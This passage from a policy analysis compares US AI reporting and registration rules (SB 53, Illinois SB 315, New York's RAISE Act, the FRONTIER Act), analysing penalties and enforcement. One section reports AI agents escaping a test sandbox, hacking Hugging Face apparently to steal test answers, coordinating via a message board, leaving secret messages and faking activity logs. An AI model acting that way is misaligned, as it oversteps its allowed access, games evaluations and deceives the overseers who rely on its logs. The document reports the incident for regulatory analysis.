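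The larger gap is that nobody seems to have a comparable figure from before 1989. The 58% figure shows that many companies do not file when failing to file has few consequences, but not how many more would file if their exemption depended on it.

Publicity also seems to have discouraged filing. Filing rates fell after the SEC moved the forms online, where anyone could search them. Companies that filed were more likely to face lawsuits from "patent trolls", firms that buy patents to sue over them. When states passed laws against such lawsuits, filing increased. This supports Hadfield's preference for confidential AI filings, since a developer that fears exposure may be more willing to file in private.

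The SEC rarely punished companies for failing to file Form D. Under the 1989 rule it first needed a court injunction, which the SEC itself considered rare, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Regulation D, Form D and Rule 156*. In July 2013, the SEC (2013) proposed barring a company from the most important exemption for private sales for one year if it had failed to file within the previous five years. Tonkon Torp explain that the unfiled sale itself would have stayed lawful, that companies would have had 30 days to correct a mistake, and that the year would have begun only once they filed. The SEC did not adopt the proposal, but in late 2024 it fined several companies between $60,000 and $195,000 each for not filing the form.

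The 2013 idea would suit AI quite well. A developer that failed to register could keep its current model running but could not release another for a year, so hospitals and banks would not lose a service over a late form. The penalty would be severe for a company in a close race with its rivals, but would have less effect on a developer with no new model planned.

### From thousands of filers to about ten

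The merger studies support requiring some filing before the event, whatever its exact legal effect. Form D suggests that many companies will not comply with a reporting duty if the penalty is weak. REACH, the best guide to a precondition satisfied by filing alone, suggests that officials will get filings but cannot assume they are adequate. The US chemicals reviews give reason for caution about licences and about any waiting period that officials can extend without limit. This also matters for the waiting periods that lawmakers have proposed for AI.

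Form D filers are mostly small, little-known companies, whereas perhaps ten companies can train a frontier model. An official could check all of them against the register in a morning. Hanley and Yu found that more visible companies file more often, and a frontier developer that releases a model is highly visible. Mass non-filing is therefore unlikely for public models. Training runs and internal models are more like the exempt dialysis purchases, because officials may not learn of them unless the developer reports them.

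An AI office could also read every filing, whereas ECHA had to choose a sample. But without a settled list of tests for frontier models, the office would catch missing answers more reliably than bad ones.

The EPA's backlog may be a poor guide for the same reason. Even at the top of the forecast range for models above 10^25 operations, an office would receive about 80 new models a year, less than a sixth of the EPA's 500 applications. Each review would probably be harder, though, and one delayed decision could hold back a product millions of people were waiting for. Unlike most chemical companies with a single new substance, the developer would have the money and political contacts to press for an answer.

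Whether an AI register works will also be difficult to measure because there are so few developers. Even among 57,000 mergers, Stapp considered blocked deals too rare for any change in them to be detectable. Ten developers would provide no useful comparison group, and one company's decision whether to file could change the compliance rate by ten percentage points.

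## US reporting rules that leave training and deployment lawful

American rules for frontier AI began as reporting duties. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training or planning to train the largest models. In 2025, California required a different set of reports by state law. A company that ignores these rules may owe a penalty, but its training and releases remain lawful. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that is much like California's, except that one clause makes a filing a condition.

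### The federal reports

Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to describe their current and planned training, say who held a model's parameters and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

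Biden imposed the reporting duty without a new statute by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. It lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department therefore had to present the reports as a study of industry. In its proposed rule of September 2024, it argued that makers of military equipment increasingly rely on AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build frontier models and how safe and secure the models were. These powers to gather information are a natural basis for requiring reports, but they would be a poor basis for banning unreported training.

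Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. Its September proposal would have required quarterly reports after that. A developer that decided in March to begin a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in August would have had to email Commerce by 15 April, because each notification had to cover plans for the following six months. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a complete one. Commerce could have had all the answers before the run began, but the developer could have started without waiting for officials to read them.

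A developer could have finished a training run before it had to report it. A 70-day run planned on 20 April and started on 1 May would have ended on 10 July, five days before the next notification was due. Few companies can arrange 100,000 chips in eleven days, so this gap mattered mainly for those with their own clusters.

Commerce expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million for the whole industry, half of what the earlier example assumed for a single developer. The proposed section included no penalty, but under the Defense Production Act, wilfully withholding required information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for companies of this kind, but the person who signs the form would probably take the possibility of prison seriously.

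A separate Commerce proposal, from January 2024, covered foreign developers that rent American chips. Cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell Commerce when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The provider would normally have reported the run and kept serving the customer, whereas Heim and colleagues want providers to refuse customers that lack a required licence. The proposal went somewhat beyond reporting, because Commerce could also have restricted accounts from particular countries or customers.

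Commerce had finalised neither proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The cloud proposal kept some legal support because it also rested on an earlier order, from January 2021. The quarterly reports lost all of theirs, and nothing equivalent seems to have replaced them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with Trump at the end of that month is voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. One president had created the federal reporting duty by order, so the next could revoke it alone. A precondition for deployment created in the same way would have been just as easy to revoke.

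### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as the revoked order (DLA Piper, 2025), and fine-tuning counts toward it. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires four kinds of document.

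| Document | Who produces it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | At all times, with changes published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at deployment | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
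| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |

SB 53 does not create a register of developers or training runs. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough run, but it does not have to tell the state that the run has begun. The law also lets the company decide what its safety plan contains. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

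Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model and publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

### A missing report and a lawful release

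SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model. This wording sets a deadline for the report without making it a condition of release, unlike securities law, which makes registration a condition of selling shares. A developer that releases a model without the report can be penalized for failing to publish, but no clause lets an official suspend or recall the model.

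The hospitals and banks that use the model can therefore keep using it. The developer can be fined up to $1 million. Filing cost twice that in the earlier example, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it publish. But large developers already write most of this material for their own purposes, and they would be embarrassed to be caught without it.

An Attorney General seeking more than a fine might sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General could argue that this one is available. But publishing the report is the simplest way to end this breach, and a court would probably order that before it closed a service.

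### How a published promise becomes evidence

A large developer must publish its own framework and comply with it. If the developer promises in the framework to apply certain safeguards to any model that is good at hacking, and then releases such a model without them, it has broken the law. To prove this, the Attorney General has to show what the developer promised, that the promise applied to this model, and that the developer did not keep it. The framework is evidence of the first point, and the transparency report, which summarises the developer's own risk assessments, will often provide much of the evidence for the second.

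SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike a pesticide registration, a published framework or safety report creates no general presumption in the company's favour. SB 53 offers something similar only for incident reporting, where a developer that opts to follow a federal rule the state has designated as equivalent or stricter is treated as having met California's duty. Breaking the federal rule then also violates California law.

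This gives companies a reason to make few promises and to keep them vague. A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. An outsider who compares a release with the framework on the company's website may therefore find an apparent breach that an unpublished amendment would explain.

### The first alleged breach

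The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against dangers such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

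OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and the opinion of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

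OpenAI's reading may be right, but a clarification made with the model's release is weaker evidence of what a promise meant than one made before it was needed. The public documents cannot settle the question of autonomy because they give the company's conclusion without the information needed to check it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the model has become public.

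### The hack that California did not require OpenAI to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment cut off from the internet. The models found a flaw in the environment, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

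KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained this by saying that the duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations of this kind. The statute is somewhat wider. Three of its four definitions of an incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

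There was a reasonable case that the fourth definition applied. METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, which is not obviously the same as eliciting deception of OpenAI. The state could answer that the episode did not increase catastrophic risk enough, but the statute provides no measure for judging this. The developer judges first, and if it decides that an incident falls short, the office may never hear of it.

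The public learned of this break-in because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI then disclosed its part. Anthropic and Meta later reported incidents of their own. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover those either, nor an earlier incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

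### The Attorney General's response

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

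California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

The state can make that argument without showing that any report was missing. The argument concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models, a stage at which SB 53 requires little beyond a framework and summaries of risk assessments. The state will have to prove what happened inside the company, which is much harder than proving that a web page did not exist. A subpoena helps, and OpenAI's own published account, in which it called the hack a "warning shot", may also help. If the law had required fuller filings, the state would also have a record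 from before the hack.

### What an outsider can check

A researcher checking whether a developer complied with SB 53 when it released a new model can see whether a framework and a transparency report were online on the release date, whether the report has the required headings, and whether the two documents contradict each other. The Midas Project's complaint relied on this kind of comparison.

The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar details. It does not have to state the training compute, so the researcher cannot tell from it whether the law applied to the model. The researcher also cannot tell whether the company ran the tests it summarises, or ran them competently. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe and justify what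 they removed.

The public cannot obtain the confidential filings (incident reports and internal-use summaries) through records requests, and even the incident reports that legislators and the governor receive may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. With about ten companies in the field, the office may have to leave out a good deal to avoid identifying them. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nothing happened or that every developer decided its incidents fell below the threshold.

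Outside investigators see more, but only within limits the company accepts. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Employees are the other main source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General, and these staff are probably the most likely to know that a published summary is false.

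### Illinois requires reports and one condition

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the laws of California and New York. Unlike those laws, it requires an annual audit by an independent firm, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Auditors would be able to answer some questions that a researcher in California cannot, though the first audits are not due until 2028.

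The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* consists mostly of reporting duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, a missing safety report does not by itself make a release unlawful.

Section 18, by contrast, sets a precondition that developers meet by filing and paying alone. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement covers only the company's identity, main owners and contacts, as New York's does. The company renews it every year, or sooner if its details change or the model changes hands.

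Illinois thus attaches its strictest legal effect to the filing that developers renew each year, which is the least informative document it requires. A developer that misses the renewal is operating unlawfully, while one that renews on time but publishes nothing about a dangerous model owes a penalty for the missing report and may keep the model running.

The penalty for operating without a statement is small, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. Section 18 does not authorize suspending a statement or closing a service. The same daily penalty applies to false information until the developer corrects it, but the section does not expressly make a release unlawful when the statement is false.

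The condition may have more effect through customers. Illinois will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and a bank could check it before signing a contract, as in the scheme McKernon and colleagues propose. The list will name companies, not models, and the Act does not require the bank to check it. A bank whose contract requires its supplier to obey the law would still have reason to do so, because a developer missing from the list in 2027 may have no right to operate in the state.

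## New York's law and the bills in Congress that forbid operating without a filing

Section 18 of the Illinois law closely follows a rule that New York had adopted about three months earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that her signing memorandum criticized the first version for putting broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the rewritten law on 27 March 2026. Much of its wording comes from California's SB 53, but SB 53 has no counterpart to section 1428, which makes registration a condition of operating.

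Two bills in Congress would set conditions nationwide. The FRONTIER Act would copy New York's rule. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would forbid releasing a model unless its developer takes part in government testing.

### A register of companies

Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) forbids large developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, even partly in New York, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the supervising office's costs. That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

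The statement gives the company's names, its main address and New York offices, three contact people and its larger owners. A private company must name everyone who holds 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company names only holders of 50% or more, and most have none. So an investor who bought 6% of a private laboratory in 2023 and sold it in 2025 will appear in a 2027 filing, but a fund with 9% of a publicly traded rival will not.

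Section 1428 does not require the statement to mention any model. A developer that files on 1 January 2027 could train five frontier models before its statement expires two years later, and the statement would be the same as if it had trained none. State officials would learn about those models through the Act's reporting duties, which include a public report at release and regular summaries of the risks of internal use.

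DIGIT may be able to ask for more. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate section lets DIGIT write rules and consider further reporting requirements. DIGIT could argue that these provisions let it demand the planned compute of each training run. A developer would answer that the legislature listed what the statement must contain and left DIGIT only the design of the form. DIGIT has a fair case on the wording, but a new demand would fit more naturally under the section on further reporting. If it were made there, a developer who failed to comply would breach a reporting duty, but operating the model would still be lawful.

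### The federal copy

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. Section 4(k) of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), repeats New York's ban almost word for word, with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security as the filing office. Developers would renew their statements every year instead of every two years. The bill leaves out New York's phrase about all the information the office requires, so the Under Secretary would have less room to ask about models.

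The two rules cover different companies. New York's applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The federal one would apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up with $100 million in sales and $2 billion in spending over that period would have to register under the federal rule but not under New York's. Neither rule would cover a laboratory that spent $3 billion on training but had no revenue, however large its model.

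New York's law and the federal bill also treat a company's first large run differently. New York counts a company as a frontier developer if it starts a run and intends to pass 10^26 operations, and it allows no grace period. A rich newcomer therefore has to file before it starts training, so the state at least learns that another company has entered the field. The federal bill doesn't mention intention, so a developer could argue that an unfinished model is not yet a frontier model. It also gives a company 90 days to file after it first qualifies, and the 70-day run in the earlier examples could be over by then.

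### Taking part in tests without having to pass them

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over a system's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could release a system without meeting those duties, but the bill has no register.

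The department would test for dangers such as a system deceiving its operators or helping a foreign adversary build weapons, and would then give the developer a report. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release its model immediately even if it performed very badly. This requirement would give officials far more information than a disclosure statement, but it is weaker than a licence.

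The bill's effect depends largely on what it means to "participate". A developer might join the programme on 1 March and want to release its model on 15 March, when the testers need until June. If participation means joining and supplying what officials request, the March release is lawful. If it means completing the tests, the developer has to wait, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. Officials could then hold back a model by continuing to test it, with even less pressure to finish than the EPA has under chemicals law. The first reading seems better, because the bill requires the department to "offer" testing and makes release depend on the developer's cooperation rather than on a finished report, but an added sentence in the bill could settle the question.

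Cooperation could require much more than filling in a form. A developer might have to give a government laboratory a copy of its model parameters, which are among the most valuable things it owns, and an extra copy increases the risk of theft. A developer that refused could not lawfully release the model.

The bill also gives some support to the fear that modest conditions grow into licences. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including "licensing requirements". It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, among them nationalization. But the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and a licensing system would need a new law.

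### What the fines come to

| Rule | Fine for operating without the filing | Over a year | Expected cost at a 30% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | $1,000 a day | $365,000 | About $110,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | About $1.1 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (no participation in testing) | At least $1 million a day | At least $365 million | At least $110 million |

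The smallest company that New York's rule covers takes in about $1.4 million a day, or roughly the daily fine every minute. A full year of fines would cost it 0.07% of its revenue. The federal fine is a larger share of revenue for a company with low sales. At the threshold of $50 million over three years, a year of fines ($3.65 million) is about 22% of annual revenue, though only about 1% of what the company must spend on AI to be covered. The Senate bill has no revenue threshold. A year of its minimum fines would equal 73% of annual revenue for a company at New York's threshold, and a university that trained a large enough model and released it without taking part would owe the same amount.

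Neither $110,000 nor $1.1 million would be a large enough penalty for the developer in the earlier example, which needed $2 million to register. But the $2 million figure assumed a filing about a model. A disclosure statement probably takes a lawyer a few days, and a well-known company's absence from the list is easy to notice, so even New York's fine is probably larger than the cost of the paperwork.

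Two other burdens could matter more. Some private companies may dislike naming their investors, particularly because section 1428 expressly keeps only the contact details off the published list. Each developer also has to pay a share of the office's budget. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for the RAISE Act at $10.4 million. If ten companies divided that equally, each would pay about $1 million, nearly three times the yearly fine. A developer could not avoid this payment simply by staying off the register, because DIGIT can also levy an amount equal to the unpaid share. The Act calls the shares "pro rata" but does not specify what they are in proportion to, so a company with $600 million in revenue and one with $400 billion could disagree about how much each owes.

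The low fine has the advantage of keeping the penalty for a missed update small. A statement must be renewed whenever its details materially change, and neither New York's law nor the federal bill allows a grace period. If an investor's stake in a private laboratory rises from 4% to 6% and nobody updates the form, the company may be operating all of its models unlawfully. A week's delay would cost it $7,000 at $1,000 a day, but $7 million at $1 million a day.

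### Whether the larger penalties apply

New York and the FRONTIER Act both contain a second, much larger penalty, and neither states clearly whether it covers a missing disclosure statement.

Section 1427 of the New York State Senate text lets the Attorney General sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires, and Wiley counts the disclosure statement among those documents. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the $1,000 fine and the Attorney General's penalties as distinct provisions, but does not settle whether one missing statement could lead to both.

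Wiley's reading is stronger, although a developer could point out that the legislature used "filed" for disclosure statements and "transmit" for the summaries of internal risk, and that it wrote a separate fine for the disclosure statements. A company that files a document with an office has transmitted it in any ordinary sense, and section 1428 makes the daily fine payable "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act. The practical difference may be small, since the larger penalty depends on how severe the violation is. A missing list of addresses is unlikely to attract the full $1 million, which would equal 1,000 days of the smaller fine.

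Section 1427 lets the Attorney General recover money but not have a service closed. A more general state law, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop persistent illegality in business, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law. The wording of section 1428 could matter in such a case because it makes operating the model illegal, not just failing to file. But as in California, a judge would probably order the company to file first.

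The question matters more under the FRONTIER Act because the two possible penalties differ by a factor of a hundred. Section 4(j) sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a developer that "violates this section", and lets the US Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to comply. State attorneys general who have opted in could do the same. The registration rule is in section 4, so, read literally, the Act could make a developer without a statement owe $365 million a year instead of $3.65 million. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists registration among the duties in section 4 and then describes the $1 million penalty for the section, without mentioning the $10,000 fine.

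However, courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one. Congress would have had little reason to set a fine of $10,000 for a missing statement if prosecutors could always ask for up to $1 million. The bill also lacks the language about additional penalties that New York's law has. A court could reasonably limit the fine to $10,000.

The injunction is different because section 4(k) has no injunction provision that the general one could contradict. The better reading is therefore that a court could order a developer to comply with the registration rule by either filing or not operating. Under section 4, a court could in principle close the service of a developer that refused to file, though one that had forgotten would end the matter by filing. Congress could remove the doubt about monetary remedies by adding a few words to either subsection.

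### Whether officials can refuse or suspend a filing

Neither section 1428 nor section 4(k) lets officials refuse, withdraw or suspend a statement. Both require the developer to have "filed" a statement, which it can do alone. The developer therefore does not have to wait for an official to act, unlike the copyright owner in *Fourth Estate*, who had applied for registration but could not sue until an official acted.

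Officials control the form, and an office could treat a half-empty one as no statement at all. It would then have to prove this to collect the fine, which in New York requires notice and a hearing. Both rules also list false information separately from operating without a current statement. This suggests that a false statement still counts as a filing, and that the developer owes a fine but may keep its models running. New York's daily fine for false information applies while the developer fails to correct it, so a developer that corrects it promptly might owe almost nothing.

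The payment requirement gives the offices a little more leverage. Both rules require a developer to have paid as well as filed, so as they are worded, a company that disputes its bill is operating unlawfully until it pays. But the amount is not supposed to depend on how dangerous the company's models are, and an office that used a bill to hold back a worrying model would have a weak legal case.

### A separate power to stop a model

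Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement. The developer would first have a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary decided that there was no time. An order that reached the developer on 1 March would run as follows:

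- By 11 March, the developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
- If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide.
- The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began, unless a final order replaces it. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
- A final order made on 15 April lapses on 14 July, after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

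A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A developer earning $10 million a day could therefore lose $450 million before a judge considered whether the government had its facts right.

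Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the registration fine, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the parameters and ran them alone.

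The sponsors could have let the Under Secretary suspend a developer's registration instead of issuing emergency orders, as the FDA can for a food plant. Their summary doesn't explain why they kept registration separate from the emergency power, but the structure of the bill suggests some good reasons. The register lists companies, so suspending an entry would make all of a company's frontier models unlawful, including harmless ones that hospitals use. An emergency order can name one model, or restrict only certain customers, uses or means of access. It can also reach frontier developers below the spending threshold, which the register leaves out. And because a disclosure statement contains nothing about danger, officials would need the same evidence and hearings whichever power they used.

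Separating the powers also protects developers from officials who might use paperwork as a pretext. Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials tried to close a service over a late form when their real concern was the model's abilities, the developer could ask a court to declare the closure unenforceable.

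One drawback is that the government would have few options before an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to have tools for making companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier, which would report on their safety measures at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developers would have to respond to the recommendations, but the bill has no express penalty for rejecting them. Prosecutors could act if a developer had also broken its own published safety framework, because that would violate section 4.

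Section 8 may reach further than Fathom's criticism assumes. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk is only the possibility of a disaster, so a model that carries a catastrophic risk today would seem to qualify even if nobody expects a disaster soon. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, as the sponsors presumably want, but the definition would support a Secretary inclined to act early.

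### Preemption and the bills' chances

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalize frontier safety laws in those states.

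The clause is less certain to displace section 1428. New York could argue that collecting a list of a company's owners and telephone numbers involves no disclosure about catastrophic risk, no audit and no incident report. The bill mentions state rules that make a developer obtain "registration" as a condition of developing or releasing a model, but it does so in the definition of auditing, as an example of requirements that relate to reducing catastrophic risk. A New York developer files a form and does not have to obtain anyone's approval. However, the sponsors' stated aim favors displacing the section, and a court may well give that some weight. If New York won, developers would file nearly the same statement with the state and the federal government, and the state would lose its safety reports but keep its ownership and contact records.

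Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal registration duty would begin a year later. If section 9 did displace New York's rule, there would be no register of this kind in New York during that year.

The bill has not come near a vote. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. Then Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

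Section 1428 might not survive even that narrower clause. New York is less strict than the federal bill in two respects, since its fine is a tenth as large and its statements remain valid for twice as long. It is stricter on newcomers, who don't get the 90 days that the federal bill allows. The drafters would need to choose whether the clause compares whole laws or individual rules, because the two methods would give different results.

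The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. Unless they pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Little time remains, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a session already crowded with defence, farm and transport bills, with government funding due to run out on 11 December. The new majorities make a federal law more likely next year, but not necessarily one with a registration condition, since none of the changes Lau and colleagues describe concerns section 4(k).

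### New York prepares for the first filings

New York's rule will therefore almost certainly take effect first. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. The unit had a leader but was still hiring. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that James's office has also encouraged employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing.

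The division of work between the two offices could slow a dispute over an unfiled statement. DIGIT runs the register and can impose the $1,000 fine, but only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties. If DIGIT thinks a company should have registered and the company denies that its model passed 10^26 operations, the form will not settle the question, because it does not ask how much compute the model used. DIGIT would have to look for evidence elsewhere or ask the Attorney General to investigate.

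The state is also building some technical expertise. On the day the portal opened, Hochul announced a research centre at Binghamton University where about 80 researchers will test AI systems. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies make public, and that the RAISE Act does not give it access to unreleased models. For those, New York will depend on the developers' summaries of internal risk. DIGIT's guidance makes these summaries due 30 days after each quarter ends, so the first ones for a full quarter under the Act should arrive by the end of April 2027.

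## The European Union's notification, registration and presumption rules

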